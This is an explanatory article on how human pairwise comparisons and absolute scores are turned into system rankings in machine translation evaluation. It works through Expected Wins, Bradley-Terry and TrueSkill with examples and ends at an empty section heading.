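# Ranking models from pairwise human comparisons (TrueSkill, Expected Wins) and from averaged absolute scores

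## What are the two ways of turning human judgements into a ranking?

Human evaluation of machine learning systems means asking people to judge the systems' outputs, then ranking the systems from best to worst by those judgements. Researchers use it mostly for programs that write, such as machine translation systems, chatbots and grammatical error correctors (programs that repair the mistakes in a learner's sentence). All of these also have automatic metrics, many of which measure how far an output overlaps with a translation or correction that a person wrote. Such metrics are cheap and repeatable, but a good translation can use quite different words. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the organisers of the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest in which research groups translate the same texts, have held since its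 start in 2006 that human opinion should be the final authority. They publish the human ranking as the official result and also use it to grade the metrics, which researchers call meta-evaluation. A metric is good if its ranking of the systems is close to the human one.

A *system* is any model or program whose outputs people rank. An *item* is one test input that every system responds to, such as a sentence to translate. A *judge* assesses the outputs and may be a researcher, a professional translator or a paid worker from an online marketplace. An automatic metric can also replace human judges.

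In a *pairwise judgement*, a judge compares two outputs for the same item and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) represents each judgement by the item, the two systems and the outcome (better, worse or equal). Alternatively, the judge can look at one output on its own and give it an *absolute score*, such as 70 out of 100.

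Ranking systems from human judgements involves two decisions. *Elicitation* is how a campaign collects the judgements, by comparing or by scoring. There are usually thousands of them, from many judges on many items, and *aggregation* is how they become a single value for each system. The main options for aggregation are an average and a *rating algorithm*, which turns wins, losses and ties into one strength value per system. People often treat the two decisions as one, because comparisons usually go into a rating algorithm and scores usually go into an average.

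### Comparing: the five-way ranking task

WMT has collected both absolute scores and comparisons. In 2006 and 2007 its judges scored each translation on five-point scales, once for fluency and once for adequacy (how much of the meaning came through). According to the ten-year review by Bojar and colleagues, the organisers dropped this method because the scores were inconsistent and the judges' distributions had very different shapes, often skewed in opposite directions, which left no clear way to combine scores from different judges. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two translations is better. WMT introduced sentence ranking in 2007, and by 2011 it was the contest's only method of human evaluation.

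In the standard form of the task, the judge sees a source sentence, a human reference translation, and up to five outputs from anonymous systems in random order. The judge ranks the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. Software then converts the ranking into pairwise comparisons, ten for a set of five outputs. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives a real example from the 2010 German–English contest. The judge ranked JHU first, BBN-COMBO second, RWTH and RWTH-COMBO joint third, and CMU fourth. JHU therefore gets four wins and BBN-COMBO three. The two RWTH systems each beat CMU and tie with each other, for a total of nine wins and one tie from a single ranking.

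Ranking several outputs at once is attractive because it is fast. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that judges took 5 minutes and 12 seconds on average for a set of three rankings, which is under two minutes per ranking and about ten seconds per pairwise judgement. Speed matters because there are so many possible comparisons. Ten systems competed in German–English that year on a test set of 2,999 sentences, which makes 134,955 possible comparisons, and the campaign collected 20,937. The organisers tried showing more and fewer outputs at a time and settled on five as a compromise between efficiency and reliability.

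When the software converts a ranking into pairs, it discards the size of the gap between ranks, so first against second counts the same as first against fifth. This is deliberate, because the judges' instructions give the numbers no meaning beyond their order. The ten judgements from one ranking are also not independent. If a judge ranks JHU above RWTH and RWTH above CMU, then JHU is automatically above CMU, whereas ten separate comparisons could contradict each other. The methods that turn the pairs into a ranking nevertheless treat them as independent, as Sakaguchi and colleagues point out.

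Systems that share the same underlying technology often produce the same sentence. In the 2016 data, the judge saw such a sentence only once, and another distinct output took the free place. Five outputs could then represent six systems, which gives fifteen pairs instead of ten. As a result, 32,499 rankings yielded 569,287 pairwise judgements, where ten per ranking would have given 324,990. The extra judgements are legitimate, because a verdict on a sentence applies to every system that produced it. But they are copies of decisions already in the data, so treating the total as a count of human decisions overstates the evidence.

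Pairwise judgements don't rank the systems by themselves, and Lopez showed that the same judgements can produce different rankings depending on the method used. He checked 25 tasks from the 2010 and 2011 contests for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only nine tasks had none. For the other sixteen, no ranking could agree with every head-to-head result. Even when a fully consistent ranking existed, the official formula could produce a different one. In one 2011 task between Czech and English, a system that had beaten every rival head to head came third under the official formula, which at the time credited ties as well as wins.

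### Scoring one output at a time

WMT returned to absolute scores in 2016 with a trial of *direct assessment*. The judge sees one translation beside a reference and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how adequately the translation expresses the reference's meaning. The organisers chose to show one translation at a time because a system in a five-way ranking may look better or worse depending on which other systems appear with it.

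Judges differ in how they use the scale, so the organisers first standardised each score using that judge's mean and standard deviation. They then averaged the standardised scores for each system and ranked the systems by their averages. The five-point scales had failed because there was no agreed way to make different judges' scores comparable. Direct assessment provides one. It also uses a finer scale and removes workers who do not reliably score deliberately damaged translations below the undamaged versions.

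### Mixing the two

Pairwise comparisons don't have to go through a rating algorithm, and absolute scores don't have to be averaged. Scores can be converted into pairwise judgements without any further work by a judge. For each item, the output with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) describes a field that routinely used different procedures for human and automatic evaluation. Human evaluators compare outputs sentence by sentence, and a rating algorithm produces the ranking. Most automatic metrics score each sentence, and researchers then average the scores or pool the underlying counts and sort the systems. To make the procedures match, the three researchers converted the metric's scores for each sentence into pairwise results. If three systems score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, for instance,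 the third beats both others and the first beats the second. They fed these results to TrueSkill, a rating algorithm that keeps an estimate of each system's strength and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every comparison.

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) did the same across several language tasks. It separates an evaluation into systems, a test set, a metric that scores each output, and an "aggregation mechanism" that uses those scores to decide which system is better. The mean is one such mechanism, and a model of wins and losses is another that can run on the same scores.

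Pairwise comparisons can also be turned into averaged scores. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators assess the same translations under several set-ups. In one, translators saw two translations side by side and marked one as better or much better, or the two as about the same. Instead of using a rating algorithm, the researchers gave the worse translation one penalty point, or two if it was much worse, and averaged the points for each system. In another set-up, translators also saw two translations together but marked the errors in each, so each translation received its own score. "Compare or score" is therefore too coarse a description of how judgements are collected, because what judges see and what they report can vary separately.

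Scores determine which model won each item, but a list of winners is not enough to recover the scores. A campaign that collects scores can therefore use either kind of aggregation.

### Three systems and five sentences

In an invented example, three translation systems, A, B and C, each translate five sentences, and a judge scores every translation from 0 to 100.

| Sentence | A | B | C | Order on this sentence |
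|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 78 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 70 | 73 | 74 | C, B, A |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | 55 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 75 | 78 | 70 | B, A, C |
| 5 | 90 | 40 | 60 | A, C, B |
| **Mean** | **75** | **67** | **67.4** | |

Averaging the scores puts A first with 75, then C with 67.4, then B with 67. The same fifteen scores can also be treated as head-to-head matches. B beats A on four of the five sentences and C on three, and A beats C on four, so the order becomes B, A, C. B moves from last to first only because the scores are aggregated differently.

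### Latent strength and the Bradley-Terry model

Many rating algorithms assume that each system has a *latent strength*, a single unobserved number that governs how often the system wins. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer's impression of the same item, such as a handwriting sample, varies from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone placed each item on a scale at its most common impression. The closer two items are on the scale, the more evenly judgements between them split, so the share of "better" judgements measures the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where impressions of every item vary equally, an 80 per cent share such as B's against A puts the two about 1.2 standard deviations apart.

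Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best-known formula of this kind in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each system has a positive strength, written π, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, since multiplying every strength by ten leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, and a common convention makes the strengths add up to 1. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry later found it again independently (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The Bradley-Terry model links strength to win rate with a logistic curve, while Thurstone's uses a normal curve. In practice the two usually give very similar results.

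With only two systems, the strengths are proportional to the wins. B beat A by four to one, so from those matches alone B's strength is four times A's and its estimated chance of winning is 0.8. With three systems, the strengths must account for all the matches at once. In the example, B has seven wins, A five and C three, and the best-fitting strengths are about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. These give B an estimated chance of 0.64 against A, A 0.64 against C, and B 0.76 against C, while the actual win rates were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The fit is loose because the model has only two free parameters to describe three win rates, and five sentences are far too few to show whether the misfit is more than chance.

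With more data, the assumption can be tested by comparing the wins implied by the fitted strengths with the actual wins. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that the model usually fitted well in long experience with food and consumer tests. When it fitted poorly, one or more products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which could sway judges whenever such a product was in the pair. TrueSkill also assumes a latent strength, with a normal curve like Thurstone's. Expected Wins, which WMT has also used, assumes no latent strength and is calculated directly from each system's win rate against each opponent.

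## How does Expected Wins compute a ranking?

Expected Wins computes a system's win rate against each opponent, leaving out ties, and averages these rates. WMT made it the official score in 2013, after six years of using two simpler ratios whose faults explain most of the design of Expected Wins.

### The case against rewarding ties

From 2007 to 2011 the organisers of WMT scored each system by

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

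and counted every pairwise judgement that involved it. A tie earned as much as a win, and both systems collected the credit. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, went back over the 2010 judgements and found that 16.8 per cent of them were ties. Systems that resemble each other tie more often, so a system could climb the table by being ordinary. In that year's English–Czech task, the Charles University system CU-BOJAR, which used the same underlying toolkit as several rivals, scored 65.6 per cent, and the commercial program PC-TRANS scored 62.1. On outright wins alone, PC-TRANS led by 49.4 to 45.0. About a fifth of CU-BOJAR's comparisons had ended in ties, against an eighth of PC-TRANS's.

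Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, illustrate the problem with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie the remaining third, so both score 2/3. They then add an exact copy of B under another name. B always ties with its copy, which raises its score to 5/6, while A stays at 2/3.

To correct this bias, Bojar et al. (2011) proposed dropping ties from both the numerator and the denominator, leaving wins / (wins + losses). Keeping ties in the denominator alone, as in the figures of 45.0 and 49.4, would reverse the bias, because each tie would then count as a loss. Without ties, CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS both score 0.57, and adding a copy of B no longer raises B's score.

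They also objected to including the human reference translation, which WMT mixed in with the systems' outputs to catch careless judges. Judges ranked it above or level with the other translation in 96 per cent of comparisons, so a system that happened to be compared with it often would have extra losses. The data support this only weakly, since the correlation between a system's exposure to the reference and its final score was −0.11 across all language pairs. It was −0.43 for English–German, but with only 18 systems that could be due to chance, and it was positive for Spanish–English, at 0.34. WMT still stopped counting comparisons with the reference in 2012.

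### Pooled and averaged win rates

The official score in 2012 was the new ratio, wins / (wins + losses), calculated from all of a system's comparisons pooled together. That year's organisers only proposed Expected Wins, as one of several alternatives to the pooled ratio (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012, *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*), although Sakaguchi and colleagues give 2012 as its first year.

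The contest organisers proposed Expected Wins because a pooled score depends on which opponents a system happens to face, and they had seen this effect in their own contest. In earlier years, participants who served as judges could not rank their own systems. When the makers of a very good system did a lot of judging, competing systems rose in the running results that the organisers showed during the campaign, because they faced weaker opposition in those rankings.

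Suppose a system wins 80 per cent of 90 comparisons with a weak rival and 30 per cent of 10 comparisons with a strong one. Its pooled win rate is 0.75 (75 wins out of 100), while the average of the two rates is 0.55. If the system had met the strong rival 90 times and the weak one 10 times, the pooled rate would drop to 0.35 and the average would still be 0.55.

Expected Wins is this average. With n systems, and with wins(i, j) for the number of times judges placed system i above system j, the score is

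score(i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ wins(i, j) / (wins(i, j) + wins(j, i))

where the sum runs over every opponent j. The 2012 organisers had a football league in mind, in which each team plays all the others. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013), in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, explain the score as a probability: pick an opponent, a sentence and a judge at random, and ask how likely the judge is to rank the system's translation higher. Since ties don't count, it is strictly the chance of winning when the judge has a preference.

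For the three systems and five sentences in the earlier example, the calculation needs only the head-to-head results.

| System | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Expected Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | **0.3** |

The order is B, A, C, the same as the Bradley-Terry strengths gave. The scores average 0.5 because the two win rates in every pair add up to 1.

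The formula often appears with n in place of n − 1, including in Sakaguchi and colleagues' paper and the 2013 WMT report. Dividing by the number of systems instead of the number of opponents shrinks every score by the same factor, here to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, and doesn't change the ranking. WMT seems to have divided by the number of opponents in practice, because the thirteen French–English scores it published in 2013 average 0.50. Dividing by thirteen would have given an average of 0.46.

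Averaging changes the scores very little when software draws the opponents at random. For the fifteen English–German systems of 2012, no score moved by more than 0.005 between the pooled and the averaged versions, and the rankings differ only in the order of two pairs of neighbours. *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) compared the methods on simulated contests with a known true ranking. Koehn gave each of fifteen imaginary systems a true average quality, drew translations of varying quality around it, and generated judgements from random sets of five. With 10,000 pairwise judgements, the pooled ratio put 13.2 per cent of system pairs in the wrong order and Expected Wins 13.1 per cent. With 50,000, both put 6.4 per cent in the wrong order. The 2013 organisers cited this simulation when they adopted Expected Wins, but it shows no measurable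 gain over pooling. The argument for averaging depends on some pairs meeting far more often than others.

Averaging has a drawback in those same contests, because it gives a win rate based on ten judgements as much weight as one based on ninety. In the example above, one more win against the strong rival would raise the averaged score by 0.05 and the pooled score by 0.01.

### Opponent strength and missing ties

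Sakaguchi and colleagues criticise win ratios for ignoring how hard each match was, which lets a system rank highly because it happened to be paired with weak opponents. This is a serious problem for the pooled ratio but less so for Expected Wins, because once every pair has met, all systems have faced practically the same opponents. If some pairs have never met, the formula has no win ratio for them, and leaving them out of the average benefits a system that never faced the strongest rival. A model of latent strength can estimate the missing ratio from results against common opponents, but Expected Wins cannot. Expected Wins also gives every opponent equal weight, so a system's score depends on which other systems entered.

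Expected Wins also discards ties. Suppose two systems meet 100 times, tie 90 times, and split the rest eight to two. Expected Wins gives the first system a win rate of 0.8, as if it had won 80 of 100 comparisons without a tie. Counting each tie as half a win would give 0.53, which better describes two systems that judges can hardly tell apart. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that frequent ties between two systems should affect the ranking, and they endorse Hopkins and May's point that if a model needs to throw away data to avoid bias, the problem is probably the model. The WMT organisers had a practical reason to discard ties, because so many entrants shared the same software, but the 2011 critique showed only that a tie should not count as a full win and gave no reason to ignore ties altogether.

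When two systems have only tied, their win rate is zero divided by zero, so whoever runs the calculation has to choose a value. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which still uses the pooled ratio as one of several ways to rank language models, sets a model's score to 0.5 if none of its comparisons had a winner.

### Lopez's objections and his alternative

Lopez opposed every score of this kind. Two systems' win ratios come from different sentences, judges and mixes of opponents, so he considered comparing them "at best suspect". The relevant evidence for whether A is better than B is the set of judgements that compare the two directly. Expected Wins answers his objection about the mix of opponents, but the sentences and judges still differ from pair to pair.

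Lopez's alternative is to find the ranking that contradicts the head-to-head results as little as possible. For each pair of systems, the winner's margin is the number of judgements in its favour minus the number against. A ranking that places the loser above the winner gets that margin as a penalty, and the best ranking has the smallest total penalty. In the A, B, C example, B leads A by three judgements and C by one, and A leads C by three, so the ranking B, A, C has no penalty. Finding the best ranking is in general a hard computational problem (the "minimum feedback arc set"), but Lopez's program ranked all 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011 in a few minutes.

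Over those tasks, Lopez's rankings had a total penalty of 396, compared with 979 for the pooled ratio without ties and 1,140 for the official ratio with ties. The 2010 French–English contest alone added 61 to his total. His method was bound to come first because it minimises this penalty. The gap between the other two is more informative and favours leaving ties out, although Lopez thought the improvement too small to justify the change.

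Callison-Burch and colleagues replied with an example in which A beats B 100 to 0 and C 60 to 40, while B and C split their comparisons 50–50. Lopez's method cannot choose between the orders A, B, C and A, C, B, because neither contradicts any result. Expected Wins ranks C above B because C did much better against A. The scores are 0.8 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.25 for B.

Lopez's method can also let a narrow and uncertain result decide first place, as happened with real data from the 2012 English–German task. It ranked the rule-based system RBMT-4 first, although RBMT-4 had tied with RBMT-3 and had beaten ONLINE-B by only 45 per cent to 42, a difference that was not statistically significant. Expected Wins, which compares each system with the whole field, gave ONLINE-B a score of 0.640 and RBMT-4 a score of 0.578. When the organisers resampled the judgements to see how far each rank could shift,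 ONLINE-B stayed in the top two and RBMT-4 stayed below them.

The ratios also did better in Koehn's simulation, where Lopez's method put 17.6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order at 10,000 judgements. However, Koehn gave each system a single true quality, so any cycle in his data had to be noise. If real judges have good reasons for a cycle, the simulation can't show what an average hides. Hopkins and May found the original worry about unlucky opponents plausible, but said that Lopez had not checked how much it mattered and that, with random pairings, the problem fades as judgements accumulate.

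### The Borda count

Expected Wins applies an old voting rule, the Borda count, to comparisons between systems. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it in the eighteenth century for elections in which every voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for each rival placed lower. If the five sentences in the example are the voters, B earns 2, 1, 2, 2 and 0 points, for a total of 7, while A earns 5 and C earns 3. Each system took part in ten comparisons, so dividing by ten gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 again. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise defines the Borda count as the average win probability against all other items. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) uses "Borda score" for the same quantity but estimates it with a different formula, a pooled ratio.

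Expected Wins shares a known weakness of the Borda count, which is that a candidate who beats every rival head to head can still lose. Suppose X beats Y and Z 55 per cent of the time each, and Y beats Z 90 per cent of the time. X scores 0.55, but Y scores 0.675 and ranks first because it beats Z so often and loses to X only narrowly. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. Y is more likely to beat an opponent picked at random, but someone choosing only between X and Y should take X.

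### Few assumptions, no settings

Expected Wins does not assume that a single latent strength explains every result, but it loses little when one does. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) shows that if win rates depend only on the difference in strength, ranking models by their chance of beating a random rival gives the same order as ranking them by strength. *fev-bench*, a 2025 benchmark for forecasting models, proves the matching result for observed data. If all models run on the same tasks, their average win rates and their fitted Bradley-Terry strengths rank them identically. This is because fitting Bradley-Terry makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. When schedules are equal, a stronger model has a higher predicted win rate against every shared opponent, so it must have more wins.

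Shah and Wainwright also proved that counting wins recovers the right order with high probability whatever the win rates, even when no such model holds. Neighbouring systems' scores must be far enough apart, and the proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to meet and that there are no ties. The necessary gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so separating systems half as far apart takes about four times as many comparisons. They also showed that no method can reduce this gap by more than a constant factor, even when the data are known to follow a Bradley-Terry model.

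Expected Wins is also easy to audit, because anyone with the table of head-to-head wins can recompute a score by hand and see which opponents raised or lowered it. It has no starting value to choose or update rate to tune. The order of the judgements does not affect the scores, because the formula uses only their totals, whereas TrueSkill can produce slightly different values when the order changes.

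## How does TrueSkill compute a ranking?

TrueSkill estimates each system's strength and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill* (2006), designed it at Microsoft to find evenly matched opponents for players on Xbox Live, the company's online gaming service. They needed a rating that worked for teams and for games with many players, which the Elo ratings used in chess do not handle directly. The rating also had to settle quickly, because newcomers may already be experts at similar games. A single result is weak evidence, because the weaker player sometimes wins by luck (Winn, *Meeting Your Match*). Translation contests are similarly noisy, since the better system sometimes produces the worse sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted TrueSkill to these contests in 2014, and WMT (2016) used it to rank its entrants.

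### Skill, performance and draws

TrueSkill assumes that each player has an unknown skill. It uses the results so far to estimate that skill as a normal distribution, where the mean μ is the best estimate and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. A player's performance in one game is the skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. In a translation contest, skill is a system's general quality, and performance is how good one of its translations looks to one judge.

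The player with the higher performance wins, unless the two performances differ by less than a draw margin, ε. For players with skills s₁ and s₂,

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((s₁ − s₂ − ε) / (√2 · β))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no draw margin, this is Thurstone's simplest case.

On Xbox Live every new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and β is half the starting σ, or 25/6. A player whose skill is β higher than the opponent's wins 76 per cent of the time. The draw margin ε comes from the share of games that end in draws. If equally skilled players draw 10 per cent of their games, ε is about 0.74 on this scale.

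### The update after one match

Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of both skills after a result, but that distribution is no longer normal. TrueSkill replaces it with a separate normal distribution for each player, with the correct mean and variance, and starts the next match from there. The calculation needs the total variance of the difference between the two performances:

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

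If W is the winner and L the loser, the means change as follows:

μ_W ← μ_W + (σ_W² / c) · v

μ_L ← μ_L − (σ_L² / c) · v

Both variances shrink, each by its own factor:

σ_W² ← σ_W² · (1 − (σ_W² / c²) · w)

σ_L² ← σ_L² · (1 − (σ_L² / c²) · w)

The quantities v and w depend on how surprising the result was. Let t = (μ_W − μ_L) / c be the winner's lead before the match, let e = ε / c, and let N be the standard normal density. Then for a win

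v = N(t − e) / Φ(t − e)

w = v · (v + t − e)

The denominator Φ(t − e) is the probability of this result, calculated from the ratings before the comparison. The less likely the win was, the larger v is.

For a draw, t is player 1's lead, and v applies to player 1 with a plus sign and to player 2 with a minus sign:

v = [N(−e − t) − N(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

w = v² + [(e − t) · N(e − t) + (e + t) · N(e + t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

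If player 1 was ahead, v is negative, so a draw pulls the two means together. The 2006 paper is the best source for implementing the formula, because two later papers misprint it. Sakaguchi and colleagues printed w for draws without the square on v, although they ran their experiments with an existing software package. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) has a minus sign instead of a plus sign between the two products in the numerator.

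The size of an update also depends on σ. When a new system with σ = 8.33 meets an established one with σ = 1, the new system's mean moves 69 times as far, because each mean moves in proportion to its variance, σ². *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using σ to see which models need more evaluation data.

### A match and a rematch

Suppose two new systems, P and Q, have the Xbox starting values, there is no draw margin, and P beats Q. Then c² = 34.7 + 138.9 = 173.6, so c = 13.18. The two means were equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. P's mean rises by (69.4 / 13.18) × 0.798 = 4.2, and Q's falls by the same amount. Both variances shrink by about a quarter.

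Q then wins the rematch. Because P was 8.4 points ahead, t is −0.715 and v is 1.30, so the means move by 5.7 points. If P had won again, v would have been only 0.40 and the means would have moved by 1.8 points.

| | P's mean | Q's mean | σ of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any match | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.33 |
| After P beats Q | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 |
| After Q beats P | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.08 |

Sakaguchi and colleagues ranked systems by their final means. The Xbox leaderboards instead sort players by μ − 3σ, a cautious score that starts at zero and keeps players from ranking near the top until their skill estimates are fairly certain. The two methods can order systems differently when some have played far fewer matches than others.

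### Why the order of the matches matters

P and Q have each beaten the other once, but Q finishes three points ahead because it won the second match. If the order of the wins were reversed, P would finish three points ahead. The model assumes that skills do not change, so the order should not matter, and the exact Bayesian estimate under the model's assumptions is 25 for both.

The discrepancy comes from the approximation TrueSkill makes after each match. Once P has beaten Q, their skills are no longer independent, because if Q is strong, P is probably strong too. In the exact distribution, their correlation is 0.34. TrueSkill discards this correlation by keeping a separate distribution for each system. It also uses normal distributions, which don't match the exact shape. Keeping the correlation and approximating only the shape would reduce the final gap between Q and P from 3.1 points to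 0.9, so most of the error comes from treating the systems as independent.

*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes this independence assumption as a bias that makes the computation feasible with very many players. The assumption made sense on Xbox Live, where the model would otherwise need a correlation for every pair of players. A contest with thirteen translation systems has only 78 pairs, so there is little computational reason to assume independence.

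*TrueSkill Through Time* lists two major disadvantages of the original TrueSkill algorithm. Its skill estimates depend on the order in which it processes comparisons, and it doesn't use later results to revise what it inferred from earlier ones. If P beats Q, and Q later beats several strong systems, P's win should count for more, but TrueSkill doesn't go back and raise its estimate of P's skill.

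### Ways around order dependence

Dangauthier and colleagues address both problems by going through the results repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. Before they process a match again, they remove its earlier contribution so that no match counts twice. The order of the matches then no longer affects the final estimates. They fitted 3.5 million chess games this way in under ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, so computing time is no obstacle for a contest with hundreds of thousands of judgements. The method is available in, for example, the free R package *TrueSkillThroughTime* (Landfried, 2025).

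Sakaguchi and colleagues kept the single pass through the data and changed the settings. The Xbox version adds a small amount of variance between games, with a standard deviation τ of one hundredth of the starting σ, because players improve or lose form. Translation systems do not change during a contest, so τ became zero. Each system started with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, and the draw margin was 0.25. They also made β grow with the number of judgements, |A|:

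β = 0.025 · |A| · σ²

With 1,000 judgements, β is 6.25, which is 12.5 times the starting σ, whereas the Xbox value is half the starting σ. A large β means each judgement is very noisy evidence, so no single one changes the estimates much. The first match between two new systems shrinks their variances by 0.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the example above. The last judgement then has almost the same weight as the first, so the order matters little.

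With these settings, TrueSkill loses much of what distinguishes it from a count of wins. Suppose one system's mean is a full unit above another's, which is twice the starting σ. With 1,000 judgements, a win for the favourite moves each mean by 0.021 and an upset moves each by 0.025, whereas in the Xbox example an upset moved the means more than three times as far as the expected result. Ties also lose most of their influence, since a tie between these two systems moves each mean by only 0.003. With more judgements, β grows and these differences shrink further. Yet Sakaguchi and colleagues chose TrueSkill partly because it allows for the difficulty of each match, and they had criticised Expected Wins for discarding ties. At their settings, TrueSkill still predicted new judgements slightly better than Expected Wins.

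Tournaments between language models have stayed closer to the Xbox values. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), in which models set each other questions, starts every model at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 and makes one update for each pair of models in a round. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), a benchmark built on debates between models, uses β = 4.5 and τ = 0.01. It uses TrueSkill rather than Elo partly because the order of matches affects Elo ratings, but match order also affects the ratings from a single pass of TrueSkill. It gives as a reason for choosing TrueSkill over Bradley-Terry that adding a new model moved DeepSeek V3's score by 2.6 points under TrueSkill and by 18 under Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence because the two scales have different units (the scores were about 490 and 1,960, respectively).

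A simpler remedy is to run the calculation several times with the matches in different random orders and average the results. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, did this to rank 42 hedging phrases, such as "possible" and "cannot be excluded", by how certain they make a finding sound. Four language models acted as judges, and each compared every pair of phrases ten times in different sentences, for 34,440 comparisons in total. The researchers ran TrueSkill on ten random orders and averaged μ and σ. Rankings from a single judge's comparisons agreed closely across orders, and changing the judge made more difference than changing the order. The order had little effect because each phrase appeared in 1,640 comparisons in total.

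In the example of P and Q, averaging over the two possible orders gives the correct mean of 25 for both, but it does not correct the uncertainty. Either order ends with σ = 6.08, while the exact value is 6.38, so TrueSkill remains slightly overconfident.

For *E3mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 35,639 human comparisons of videos by the emotions that the videos express or evoke. They used TrueSkill's running estimates to help choose which videos to compare next, but computed the scores with a separate model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties and unreliable judges. After each new batch, they refitted this model to all the comparisons so far.

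The refit alone did not improve accuracy. In a test where language models judged the pleasantness of the emotions each video evoked, plain TrueSkill's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings. Refitting comparisons that TrueSkill had chosen gave 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.76 only when Gao and colleagues also changed the mix of pairs. They still preferred the refit for human judges, because standard TrueSkill cannot give less weight to an unreliable judge.

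### Sending judges to close matches

Ordinary WMT campaigns compared all pairs of systems about equally often, so judges spent much of their time confirming that the best system beats the worst. TrueSkill can direct them to closer contests, using the formula that chose opponents on Xbox Live:

quality = √(2β² / c²) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2c²))

Match quality is the chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance, as the draw margin approaches zero. It equals 1 when both skills are known exactly and are equal, and it falls as the means move apart or the uncertainties grow. After P's first win, a rematch with Q has a quality of 0.39 and a match with a new system 0.45, so P would play the new system next. Herbrich and colleagues noted that a match whose result is hard to predict is both more enjoyable for the players and more informative about their skills.

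With the enlarged β, this formula stops working for WMT. At 1,000 judgements, even two systems a full unit apart have a quality of 0.99. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a rule based only on the difference between the means. They first choose a system, such as the one with the highest variance. They then pick its opponent at random, with probabilities proportional to

1 / exp(|μ₁ − μ₂|)

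and give the judge a random sentence that both systems translated. A system one unit away is 37 per cent as likely to be the opponent as one with an identical mean, so distant pairs still meet occasionally.

They tried the rule on the 2013 French–English contest, which had thirteen systems. The first fifth of the matches were spread almost evenly across the pairs of systems, while most of the last fifth were between neighbours in the ranking. The final order was the same with 1,000 judgements as with 25,000. The 25,000 judgements, less than a third of the roughly 80,000 collected that year, were enough to separate the systems into several distinct groups. However, TrueSkill chose among judgements that WMT had already collected, rather than directing judges as they worked.

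Rabaey and colleagues tested the choice of opponents more directly by removing one hedging phrase at a time from their finished ranking and having TrueSkill place it again. The phrases landed closest to their correct positions when TrueSkill chose the opponent with the highest chance of a draw and all four language models acted as judges. With a single judge, random opponents did about as well on average as those chosen this way, but the results varied more between runs.

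Showing judges only close matches can also leave few comparisons connecting the scores of different groups of items. Gao and colleagues guarded against this by using TrueSkill to choose only half of their pairs. Another 30 per cent compared a video with one whose score they had already fixed from careful human ratings, and the remaining 20 per cent linked videos from different parts of the scale. Close matches also mean that systems face opponents of different strength, which distorts a pooled win rate. TrueSkill corrects for this through the opponents' means, but the enlarged β weakens that correction.

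### Ranking several systems in one match

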